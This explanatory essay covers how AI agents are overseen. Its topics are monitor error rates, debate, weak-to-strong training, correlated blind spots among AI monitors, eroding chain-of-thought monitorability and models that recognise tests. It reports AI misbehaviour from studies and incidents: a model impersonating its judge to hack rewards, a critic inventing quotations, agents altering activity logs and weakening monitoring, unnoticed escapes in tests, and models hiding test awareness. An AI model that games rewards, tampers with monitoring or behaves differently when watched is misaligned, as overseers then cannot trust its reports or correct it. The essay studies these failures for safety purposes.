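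Engineers usually lower a monitor's false-positive rate by making it less sensitive, which means it also catches fewer real problems. Hall and Thompson likewise found that the harder they tried to catch every real problem, the more false alarms they got.

Adding a more careful investigator after the monitor, as OpenAI does, works better. Suppose an investigating agent examines all 50,750 alerts, keeps 90% of the real ones and wrongly keeps 2% of the false ones. People then receive 720 real alerts and 999 false ones, so about 42% of the alerts they read are real. Checking them all at ten minutes each takes about 290 hours. However, 280 of the original 1,000 bad runs now go undetected, up from 200. The investigator also has to make different mistakes from the monitor, and two similar models may make the same ones.

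### Counting misconduct is easier than stopping it

A company can estimate how common misconduct is even if most of its monitor's alerts are false alarms. The company in the example could take 1,000 of its 50,750 alerts at random and have people check them. They would find about 16 real cases, which suggests roughly 800 in the whole set. Since the monitor detects 80% of bad runs, dividing by 0.8 gives an estimate of about 1,000 bad runs. Chance alone could put the estimate anywhere from about 600 to 1,650, but that range is narrow enough to tell a rare problem from a common one. The checking would take less than 170 hours.

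The estimate depends on the detection rate being right for the company's own agents. If the monitor catches only 40% of the misconduct, the true number of bad runs is twice the estimate. A company can reduce the risk of such an error by checking some runs that the monitor didn't flag, which is one use for OpenAI's random 5%.

Monitors can also detect changes in how often misconduct occurs. If misconduct became ten times as common in the example, the share of runs flagged would rise from about 5.1% to 5.75%. Across a million runs, that is 6,750 more alerts, far too many to be chance. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* similarly describes tracking flags during training to find emerging problems and help decide whether to continue. The comparison works only if the monitor's error rate stays steady, so a company has to measure that rate again when it changes its monitor or gives its agents new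 kinds of work.

Hall and Thompson largely agree. They think AI auditors are extremely useful for measuring how common bad behaviour is, but that the ones they tested aren't a feasible way to catch nearly every case.

A monitor can miss some cases and still be useful for estimating how common they are, because the company can correct for the misses on average. But to prevent harm, the monitor has to catch every dangerous attempt. If ten agents each attempt something dangerous and a monitor has an independent 80% chance of catching each one, it will catch all ten only about 11% of the time. A late alert is also just as good for counting cases, but may be as bad as no alert for preventing them.

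Large groups are easier to detect than lone agents. A monitor with only a 5% chance of flagging each misbehaving agent would flag at least one in a group of 100 more than 99% of the time, if the detections were independent. A working monitor would therefore have had many chances to catch the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face. But somebody would still have to pick out the real alert from the false ones, and a monitor might get only one chance to catch a single agent that could do serious damage.

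Companies therefore also need barriers that work before anyone reads an alert. Anthropic has cut live internet access from all its internal evaluations. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) similarly argues that companies should train frontier models without live internet access for now.

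## Can a weaker AI oversee a stronger one?

A weaker AI can oversee a stronger one if the stronger one's mistakes leave evidence that the weaker one can check. Mistakes in mathematics and code often do, and experiments in 2026 found that a strong critic can help a weak judge catch them. Nobody has shown that this works for questions whose answers stay unknown for years. Companies already face this problem, since Anthropic's monitors are weaker than the models they check, but it will be much harder once AI is more capable than any person who might step in.

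### When is checking easier than doing?

Finding the two prime numbers that multiply to 8,633 takes some trial and error, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 89 × 97 is right. Similarly, a mathematician may need years to find a proof, but if each line follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, a simple program can check it line by line. This works even for a proof of 10,000 lines written by a far more capable model. Somebody still has to confirm that the theorem is the one they wanted to prove.

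A 30-year plan for a country's pensions is much harder to check. An overseer can go through the arithmetic, but the plan may depend on how many children people have in the 2040s. If the plan is bad, the fault may not appear for 20 years, but the developer has to decide now whether to reward the model for the plan. An overseer that rewards plans for looking sound will train the model to make them look sound, whether or not they are.

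Checking work can be harder than doing it, even when a right answer exists. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Sinha and colleagues in which language models often failed to show that a subtly flawed program was wrong, even when they could write a correct one themselves. A model can write a correct program using any method that works, but to refute a flawed one it has to find the rare input that breaks it.

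### How debate is supposed to work

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a way to help judges with questions that are too hard for them to check directly:

1. Two models, Alice and Bob, receive the same question and each give an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. A judge, either a person or a weaker model, reads the debate and picks the winner.
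4. The winner gains what the loser loses, so each model learns to expose the other's mistakes.

In one example, two debaters, Alice and Bob, argue over where a traveller should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If both debaters choose their best arguments, the judge should be able to decide from this one line of argument, without knowing every argument for and against each place.

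Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that is true, each model does best by telling the truth. But if a lie takes one sentence and the refutation takes an hour of background that the judge can't follow, debate will train models to lie. Irving and colleagues accept that only experiments can settle which is true in a given field.

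They also proved a result about how much a judge could learn from a perfect debate. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,499 prime numbers below a million, one more than the true figure. She then has to say how many are in the lower half of the range and how many are in the upper half. If her two counts add up to her total, at least one of them must be wrong. Bob points to a wrong one, and Alice has to split that half in the same way. After about 20 splits only one number is left, so the judge can catch the false claim about a million numbers by checking the addition at each split and testing whether that one number is prime.

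In general, a judge with little computing time can use debate to settle any question in a class called PSPACE. This class contains every question that a computer can answer using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, even if it needs an enormous amount of time. A judge who hears from only one model can settle only questions whose answers come with evidence that is quick to check.

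The proof assumes that both debaters argue perfectly, with unlimited computing power, and that the judge follows a fixed procedure without error. Real models and people do not meet these assumptions, and Irving and colleagues describe the result as an analogy.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how little of a debate the judge needs to read. Alice writes out every step of a calculation, Bob points to one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step:

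bits the judge reads ≤ log₂(number of steps) + 3

For a calculation of about a million simple steps, that is 23 bits. Twenty identify the step for the judge to check, and the other three are that step's two inputs and its output.

This works only if Bob can find the wrong step. Alice might support a false conclusion with an argument in 1,000 steps, only one of which is false, and construct it so that neither debater can tell which. Bob may be sure that the conclusion is wrong, but if he has to guess which step is false, he has a one in 1,000 chance of being right. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes that Bob instead estimate the probability that each step is true. He can then express doubt about the argument without locating the mistake. The paper supports this with a proof about idealised debaters.

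### What happened when researchers tried debate

In the first experiment, in 2018, the judge was a very simple program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two competing agents chose which pixels to reveal.

In experiments with language models, debate tended to help when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see, and helped less when the judge could see everything. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from the debaters finding evidence for the judge, which is easier than helping it to reason.

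*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested the harder case, in which the judge sees the whole problem. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points for three of the five pairs of models and made no measurable difference for the other two.

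Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. A company could test for both conditions before relying on a critic. It could probably also keep the debate short, since the first critique provided nearly all the benefit. But five pairs of models are too few to establish a general rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge.

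Overseeing a model is harder during training, because the model can learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained one of Google's Gemini models on hard maths problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge decides the rewards.) The judge never saw the correct answers, but the researchers had them, so they could tell when the model was fooling the judge.

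Without a critic, the model soon learned to cheat by adding comments to its solutions that impersonated the judge. By 30% of the way through training, it was doing this about 90% of the time. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. When the researchers also trained the model to criticise its own solutions in a debate, its accuracy stayed close to its peak.

Peak accuracy rose only a little, from 72.6% to 74.7%. Training with the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate recovered about 45% of the gap (2.1 / 4.7). The stability is more useful than the extra two points. A company that doesn't know the correct answers can't tell when accuracy has started to fall, so it doesn't know when to stop training.

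Debate also rewarded the critic for cheating. Without a word limit, it wrote ever longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle mistake. Against a deliberately weakened judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the other side had misread the question. Kenton and colleagues think models trained by debate will exploit the judge by default unless developers restrict them. The experiments covered only maths, where a false claim is easier to expose than in a political argument or a 30-year plan.

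People may benefit more from debate than weak AI judges do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 human judgments on obscure topics in science and technology. Each question had two possible answers, and about half the judges started with a mistaken belief about the topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single model arguing for one answer didn't help.

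AI judges had mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that could be due to chance. The AI judges already knew most of the answers, so they had less room to improve. The human judges did improve, but they ended up only about eight percentage points better than a coin toss, which is far too unreliable for deciding whether a powerful model is safe.

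### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

Another approach is to train a strong model on a weak model's judgments and hope that the strong model ends up performing better than the weak one. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the method in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). The weak model labels a set of examples, and the strong model trains on those labels, mistakes included. The strong model may already be able to do the task because of its earlier training, in which case the labels mainly specify which task to do.

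Researchers score the method by the share of the performance gap that it recovers:

performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (student's full ability − teacher)

If the teacher gets 60% of questions right, the student gets 75%, and the same student would get 80% after training on correct labels, the method has recovered 15 of the 20 possible percentage points of improvement, or 0.75. In the best-known result, GPT-4 trained by a GPT-2-level teacher performed almost as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks, which was far better than its teacher but below what GPT-4 could do.

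The student can ignore scattered mistakes more easily than consistent ones. If the teacher labels a random 10% of harmless messages as threats, the student may still learn what a threat is, but if the teacher labels every message in Welsh as a threat, the student may learn to do the same. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) found similar limits in theory and in experiments. The teacher has to be fairly accurate and its confidence has to roughly match its accuracy, and too much training makes the student copy the teacher's mistakes.

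In 2026 the scores rose on a small test. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that two of its researchers spent a week improving existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Copies of Claude then worked on the problem for five more days and recovered 0.97. The teacher and student were both small open-weight models. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gains vanished in production. Anthropic also found that the copies of Claude had exploited the scoring in unexpected ways.

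Calculating any of these scores requires knowing the student's full ability, which researchers can measure because they have the correct answers. Nobody would have those answers if the model were better than every person at the task. A company could still use the method on such a model, but it couldn't calculate how much of the gap it had recovered.

### How oversight changes as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured oversight with Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare their strength. Each model had a general rating from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, and separate ratings for how well it played each of four games as the overseer and as the opponent trying to evade oversight. The gap between two ratings gives the overseer's chance of winning:

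chance = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))

If neither side has a built-in advantage and the opponent is rated 400 points higher, the overseer's chance of winning is 1 / (1 + 10), or about 9%. In a particular game, a 400-point gap in general capability may produce a larger or smaller gap in skill at that game.

| Game | Overseer's task | Estimated success at a gap of 400 | Who gains more skill from general capability? |
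|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Villagers find the one deceiver among six players | 13.5% | Overseer |
| Debate | Pick the debater with the right answer | 51.7% | Overseer |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a malicious flaw hidden in a program | 10.0% | Opponent |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | 9.4% | Overseer |

At this gap, the debate judge has almost no useful information, even though debate's success rate is far higher than those of the other three games. A judge who tossed a coin would succeed 50% of the time, while a player making random moves in the other games would almost never win.

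The last column is more encouraging. In Debate and Wargames, more capable overseers did better, while more capable opponents hardly improved. This suggests that a company could choose forms of oversight in which extra capability helps the overseer more than the opponent. In the code game, more capable opponents did much better, but mainly because they produced more working backdoors, which were no harder to spot than those of weaker opponents.

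These are rough estimates from fitted trends. In Engels and colleagues' code games, even the strongest opponents won no more than about half the time against the weakest overseers, so the 10% success rate seems to come from extending the trend beyond the models they tested. The models were also playing assigned roles, and a model actually trying to escape might behave differently.

Recchia and colleagues question the encouraging result for debate. The questions didn't get harder as the models improved, so the better judges may simply have known more of the answers. If so, the result is little evidence of whether debate helps a judge with a question it can't answer alone.

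### Chains of overseers

If the capability gap is too large for one overseer, a developer could try to cross it in smaller steps. A trusted model would oversee a slightly more capable one. If that went well, the second model would oversee a third, and so on. OpenAI's former superalignment team hoped to use its automated researcher in a similar way.

The chain works only if every link does. If four links each succeed 90% of the time, independently, the chain succeeds about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). For the chain to succeed 99% of the time, each link would have to succeed about 99.75% of the time. A failure may also go unnoticed, making an untrustworthy model the next overseer.

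Whether 66% is good depends on the alternative, which here is a single step of 800 points. The table uses the Elo formula to compare that with four steps of 200, assuming that a point of general capability is worth a point of skill to both sides. In the second row, the overseer has an advantage worth 582 points, perhaps because it can see the other model's reasoning. That advantage gives each of the four steps its 90% chance.

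| Type of contest | One step of 800 points | Four steps of 200 points |
|---|---|---|
| Even | 1% | 0.3% |
| Favours the overseer | 22% | 66% |

The chain triples the chance of success when the contest favours the overseer, but lowers it when the contest is even. In an even contest, the overseer is weaker at every link, so adding links gives it more chances to lose. Engels and colleagues found that this pattern holds in general. Their estimates for the four games already assume the best number of steps, so dividing the 400 points differently wouldn't improve them.

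The 66% figure also depends on the links failing independently. The chain would succeed 90% of the time if all four links always failed together, and 60% of the time if no two ever did. Whatever the success rate, a developer would have to repeat the process as it built more capable models. If each repetition had a 1% chance of a permanent loss of control, the chance of avoiding one would fall below half after 69 repetitions.

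### People who judge with AI help

Adding a person at the end of the chain helps only if that person can tell when the AI is wrong. Recchia and colleagues ran two studies in which people answered two-choice questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The AI was right 75% of the time, and participants knew that it was usually but not always right.

The first study had 192 participants, who gave their own answers and then discussed each question with a chatbot, GPT-3.5. Their accuracy rose to 71%, below the 75% they would have scored by accepting the AI's answer every time. Half of them had first read AI-written arguments for both answers. Reading the arguments made no clear difference to overall accuracy, but this half did better on the questions the AI got wrong.

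In the second study, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. Those with the list scored 73%, and those without it scored 74%. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested points were likely to help, so better suggestions might have produced a better result.

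The research made people more confident in the AI's answers, even when those answers were wrong. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what you already believe. For example, if a long AI answer about surgery contains five claims and only the last is wrong, someone who looks up the first four will find them all true and may trust the conclusion more. Paying people for correct answers didn't remove the effect.

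Another ten people did the research without seeing any AI answer and also averaged 73%. Two of them scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the AI's answers. Ten people are too few to show that the AI held anyone back, but the result is a good reason to have some evaluators reach their own conclusions before seeing the AI's.

The two teams used different comparisons, which may be why these results seem to conflict with the gains that Carro and colleagues found. Carro and colleagues measured whether debate improved on people's initial beliefs, many of which were wrong. Recchia and colleagues tested whether people could do better than an AI that was usually right. The second test is closer to overseeing a stronger model and much harder to pass. Both of Recchia's studies used models that are now old, and a newer model might explain its answers better or be more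 persuasive when it is wrong.

The same bias could affect a company's own safety evaluators. If they expect a new model to be safe, or know that its outputs describe it as safe, they may interpret ambiguous evidence in its favour.

In May 2026, scientists, officials and company researchers met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. They warned that developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety evaluations, and that people may struggle to understand and verify this oversight. They called for new ways to verify it. People could no longer check the oversight of a superhuman system by working out the right answers themselves.

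## What happens when AI overseers share blind spots or lose sight of the evidence?

AI models tend to make the same mistakes, so adding more AI overseers helps much less than it would if their errors were independent. Adding monitors of the same kind also doesn't improve the evidence they rely on. By late 2026, the written reasoning that monitors read had become a less reliable guide to what models were doing.

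### Why a third monitor may add almost nothing

Suppose each of three monitors misses 10% of bad cases. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same case only 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). Now suppose that 30% of each monitor's misses have a cause that affects all three, such as a type of fraud that appears in none of their training data. All three then miss the same case about 3% of the time, or 30 times as often.

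Reliability engineers call this the beta-factor model, and they have long used it for the safety systems of nuclear plants. Backup equipment protects a plant only if it doesn't all fail at once. In 2011 a single tsunami knocked out nearly all the emergency generators at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, so having spares didn't help. The formula is:

chance that all n monitors miss ≈ β × q + ((1 − β) × q)ⁿ

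Here q is the miss rate of one monitor and β is the share of its misses that have a common cause. Adding monitors shrinks only the second term.

| Monitors | All miss if independent | All miss if 30% of misses have a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 3.5% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.03% |
| 10 | Practically 0% | 3.00% |

The second monitor is well worth having, but the third lowers the joint miss rate by less than half a percentage point, and the next seven barely change it. Reducing β from 30% to 10% would cut the three monitors' joint miss rate to about 1.1%, which no number of extra monitors could do.

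The model is crude because it assumes that a common cause blinds every monitor, when it might blind only two of the three. It also treats misses as random, but an AI trying to avoid detection would favour actions that the monitors tend to miss.

Monitors can also fail together just because some cases are harder than others. Suppose three monitors catch every case in the easier half of bad cases, and each independently misses 20% of the harder half. Each monitor then misses 10% of all bad cases, but all three miss 0.4%, four times the 0.1% that comes from multiplying their overall miss rates.

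### How similar are models' mistakes?

Different models choose the same wrong answer surprisingly often. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used multiple-choice test results from two public leaderboards, one run by Hugging Face (349 models, 12,032 questions) and Stanford's Helm (71 models, 14,042 questions). For each pair of models, they looked only at the questions both got wrong, since two good models will agree on most questions because both are right.

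| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| How often a pair chose the same wrong answer | 42% | 60% |
| Expected if wrong answers were random | 13% | 33% |
| Increase if one company made both models | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Increase if both models are well above average in accuracy | 5.0 points | 13.5 points |

("Well above average" means one standard deviation, and the last row adds up three of the paper's estimates.)

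On Helm, accuracy matters much more than who made the model, so a company that buys the best model from each of three developers could end up with three monitors that make many of the same mistakes. It might even buy the same model twice without knowing. A model from Google and one from a smaller company, Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two.

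They also simulated a job market in which each firm used a model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, each using a model chosen at random, about 20% of applicants got no interview at all. If the firms' interview decisions had been independent, the figure would have been about 0.3%. Some of those applicants were probably unsuitable, so agreement isn't always a mistake. But an applicant wrongly rejected by one model was much less likely to get an interview elsewhere than the number of firms suggests.

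Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far models' mistakes overlap beyond what chance would produce. Their score builds on an older formula:

overlap = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

"Agreement" here means both models are right or both are wrong. If two models each get 90% of questions right, they will agree on 82% by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they agree on 91%, the score is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. A score of 0 means the models agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 is the maximum. Goel and colleagues refined the formula to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to allow for each model's confidence.

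They then sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. The more capable the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped. Question difficulty explained only a little of this trend.

The two papers support each other less than they seem to, because both used data from the same Hugging Face leaderboard. The models are also old, and answering multiple-choice questions is very different from reading an agent's logs. Neither paper measured how often two monitors overlook the same misconduct, so the 30% in the example is an illustration, and the true share could be higher or lower.

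### Do models favour similar models?

Earlier research had found that language models rate their own output too highly. Goel and colleagues found that using a different model as the judge doesn't remove the bias. They had nine models judge other models' written answers to 8,707 questions, without showing the judges the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84 (1 would be a perfect correlation).

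Part of this is fair, because models that resemble a good judge tend to be accurate. But the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 for every judge after adjusting for accuracy. In one case, a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family judged a much smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and Meta's Llama 67%. On the multiple-choice version of the test, Llama had scored 51% and the small Qwen model only 41%.

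This can happen without any loyalty between models, because a judge that treats a false claim as true will accept it from another model and mark as wrong any correct answer that contradicts it. Kim and colleagues' data fit this pattern: judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

A company that uses its own models as monitors therefore can't treat a clean report as strong evidence of good behaviour. Kim and colleagues recommend testing each pairing of judge and model on questions with known answers, and a company could do the same with its monitors and agents. Models might also collude to cover for one another, but shared mistakes can do similar damage without collusion.

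### What if the evidence isn't there?

Even monitors with completely different blind spots will all miss a problem if the record they read contains no trace of it. In the earlier example, 3% of bad cases got past all three monitors. If 5% of bad cases left no trace in the record, that share would rise to nearly 8%.

Written reasoning has been useful evidence because models needed to write down intermediate steps to solve hard problems. A model planning something harmful and complicated would probably have to write down part of the plan. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from several leading AI companies and other organisations, called the chance to monitor this reasoning promising but possibly fragile. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors did better when they could read a model's reasoning than when they saw only its actions, and that longer reasoning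 was usually easier to monitor.

In May 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warned that this evidence was likely to erode unless somebody intervened. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) drew on interviews with experts to examine how oversight might get worse as models improve. The lead author, Jordan Taylor, thought oversight was still decent at the time. In a personal comment, Taylor wrote that people could usually catch models that deliberately misbehaved, but that this might be "easy-mode" compared with what was to come.

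Seven months later, AISI had tested newer models and found that several of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening. Some were weakening "faster than we anticipated", according to Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) describes the main results:

- GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model could manage only problems worth about 6 minutes.
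- Recent models were better than older ones at leaving a topic out of their written reasoning when researchers told them to. They still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.
- In simulated escape tests, where the monitor saw only actions, recent models got out unnoticed more often than earlier ones. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

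OpenAI also reported in September that the reasoning of its Astra model had become significantly harder to monitor. Its agents had tried to alter records of their own activity and to weaken the monitoring of internal work. However, their reasoning in those cases still plainly showed what they were doing, and METR found no evidence that any agent had successfully tampered with its reasoning. Google DeepMind said that its Gemini 4 Argon was also harder to monitor than earlier versions.

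None of this shows that models routinely hide their plans. A model may be able to do sums without writing them down and never use that ability to deceive anyone. AISI's test of omitted reasoning relied on explicit instructions, and it has no figures for how often models omit reasoning unprompted. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* relays a stronger claim from unnamed sources, that some unreleased models show signs of concealing their reasoning. Outsiders can't check that claim, but the published evidence is worrying even without it.

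The decline may also be hard to avoid. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models with lower perplexity (those that predict text better) could do more reasoning without writing it down. Some changes to model design had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control over what a model writes in its reasoning. These measures are imperfect, but lowering perplexity is one of the main ways to make a model smarter, so developers can't simply stop.

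The November paper also weakens an earlier reassurance. In a previous study, OpenAI found that models struggled to control their written reasoning and that training after pretraining made them worse at it. OpenAI concluded that such control was unlikely to be a major risk at the time.

### Models that recognise tests

Companies also rely on tests run before a model is released. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* explains that these tests are less useful if a model can tell it is being tested and behaves better as a result.

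Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real runs but in only 0.1% of runs it believes are tests, and it recognises nine tests out of ten. Evaluators would see about 19 cases of misconduct in 10,000 tests, compared with about 100 in 10,000 real runs. Running more tests of the same kind won't correct this underestimate.

*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reported that signs of test awareness had risen from 1–2% in one of Anthropic's models to 20.6% in an experimental model. Covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed the awareness and decreased when they added it. In 96% of runs in AISI's later test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. These figures come from different tests and don't form a trend, but test awareness is no longer rare.

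Reading a model's chain of thought may not reveal all of its reasoning. According to akulakov's *claude mythos preview hides its reasoning*, Anthropic examined the internal activity of an earlier Mythos model and found that in about 29% of test sessions, the model was aware it was being tested but didn't say so. When researchers suppressed this awareness, the model behaved somewhat worse.

Tests mislead most when the model can tell them apart from real work. A model that suspects it is being tested in nearly every run may suspect the same in real use and behave well there for the same reason, so its suspicion doesn't always make the test misleading.

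### How good are the remedies?

It is easy to use monitors from different developers, but the evidence that this helps is mixed. In Kim and colleagues' data, models from different companies shared only modestly fewer mistakes, and Goel and colleagues found that the mistakes of more capable models overlapped more, even across companies. It makes more sense to choose monitors by how much their misses differ than by who made them.

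A less accurate monitor can be the better addition if it misses cases independently of the existing one. Suppose a company's monitor misses 10% of bad cases. If the company added a second that also misses 10%, but 60% of those misses shared a cause with the first monitor's, about 6.2% of bad cases would get past both. If it instead added one that misses 20% independently, only 2% would. The company would need enough labelled examples of misconduct to measure the overlap, and would have to check that the weaker monitor didn't raise too many false alarms. It might also be reluctant to let a rival's model read its internal records.

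There is also some support for training models in ways that don't teach them to hide their reasoning. OpenAI already avoids penalising models for behaviour that a monitor flags, but this is hard to do consistently. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that judging a model on each step of its reasoning might make it safer but its reasoning less informative. OpenAI's November results suggest that avoiding bad rewards won't be enough, because other parts of training and design also matter.

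*Monitoring Monitorability* found that a developer can also make monitoring easier by using a smaller model that reasons for longer, which can match a larger one that reasons briefly. The smaller model uses more computing power for the same work, so a company in a hurry has a reason not to choose it. Under Redwood Research's *proposal for tracking architecture on monitorability*, companies would publish independently verified reports on how much reasoning their models can do out of sight, which would at least let outsiders see what companies are choosing. Nobody has yet shown that such reports would change what companies build.

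Evidence that doesn't depend on the model's account is probably the best protection against false or missing reasoning. If an agent sends a file to an outside server, a network log can record the transfer whatever the agent writes. OpenAI's monitoring system already compares transcripts with such logs. Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity, which is how Anthropic detected the model's unspoken awareness that it was being tested. But a network log can't reveal that an agent deliberately gave bad advice in a research report, and the methods for reading internal activity may give wrong results.

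Collecting this evidence is expensive. In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) give the example of a bank whose agents check new clients' identities and credit histories. Recording every step could become too expensive to be practical, and other companies hold much of the data and don't share it. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misconduct is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, so a bank could begin by recording the actions that might do the most damage.

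Another proposal is to use a model that isn't an agent as a guardrail. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has argued for AI that estimates how likely an action is to cause harm but has no goals of its own. An agent's action would go ahead only if the estimate was low enough. This could make collusion less likely, since the guardrail would have no goal that collusion could serve. But it wouldn't remove common-cause failures if the guardrail and the agent were trained on similar text. The idea is still mostly a proposal, and there is much less practical evidence for it than for monitoring.

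Outside auditors have a better record, having found gaps in monitoring at OpenAI and Anthropic that the companies had missed or left open. But they can only audit what they can see, and Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that they now need access to models' internals because a model may not mention in its reasoning that it has recognised a test. According to thezvi in *AI #197*, OpenAI had agreed by December to allow some form of embedded evaluators.

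Auditors can also share a company's blind spots. METR relied partly on OpenAI's own model when it investigated the Hugging Face attack. An auditor who uses a different model, keeps separate records and doesn't depend on the company for income is more useful than one who only works elsewhere. But nobody has to accept an audit under AISI's current approach. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI offers to help write best practice and doesn't seek to make it mandatory.

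### What people still have to do

In a letter to the British prime minister published on 30 November, AISI's leaders considered what happens if AI produces more code and experiments than people can check. Companies would then have to give the checking to other AI systems, and mistakes those systems miss could affect the next generation of models, Inc. Russia reported. Even if AI does most of the checking, three jobs should stay with people.

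People have to set the rules that AI monitors enforce. Suppose an agent repairing a program finds a password in a file and could use it to finish the job. A monitor can enforce a rule that allows this or one that forbids it, but choosing the rule means weighing convenience against risk, and the people who would bear the risk should have some say. If one AI system writes the rule and another enforces it, the company may not notice that no person made that choice.

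They also have to decide how to respond to serious alerts. Shutting down an agent might stop a theft or interrupt a hospital's work, and only someone with authority over both the system and the work can properly weigh the two. In an emergency, though, it's safer to let software pause the agent immediately and require a person to approve the restart, as long as pausing is itself safe.

Somebody also has to answer for mistakes. A model can't pay compensation or lose its job, so if a company could blame its monitor, it would have less reason to buy a good one. It helps to name the person responsible for each system before anything goes wrong. That person needs the power to stop the system, or they will only be taking the blame for other people's decisions.

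### When is human review real?

The EU's AI Act will require people to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively. A company could appear to comply by having an employee approve every serious decision, even if that employee sees only what an AI system has prepared.

Suppose a reviewer handles 48 alerts in an eight-hour day, which leaves ten minutes for each. The agent's transcript contains 100,000 words and would take more than six hours to read, so an AI system summarises it on one page and recommends an action. If the summary leaves out the important step, the reviewer will miss it too, and so adds no protection against that kind of mistake.

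The reviewer's workload makes this worse. Srikumar and Nguyen note that security analysts already face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and 71% report burnout. A tired reviewer who has seen 40 correct recommendations in a row has little reason to question the next one.

The company's statistics may not reveal the problem. If reviewers accept 98% of the AI's recommendations, the recommendations may be excellent or the reviewers may have stopped checking. The company can find out by planting cases with a known problem and a wrong recommendation among the real ones, much as airports add images of fictitious weapons to X-ray scans of luggage. Reviewers who correct 45 of 50 planted cases are checking, while reviewers who correct only five are mostly approving recommendations without checking them.

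Reviewers should also be able to open the original transcript and network logs, not just the summary, and should get some randomly chosen cases that no AI has filtered. To limit confirmation bias, they could judge some cases before seeing the recommendation. All this takes time, so the company would have to give each reviewer fewer alerts or hire more reviewers. It would also have to accept that reviewers will sometimes stop expensive work that turns out to be harmless.

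## Can AI do the research that makes AI safer?

AI can already do some safety research, mainly where an automatic score shows whether an idea worked. In 2026, AI agents found ways to reduce ten known failures in language models, and their best methods beat ideas from experienced researchers. But when agents running on the same model worked on two research questions without such a score, experts rejected both resulting papers. Some of the most important safety research also lacks such a score.

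### From an idea to a safety decision

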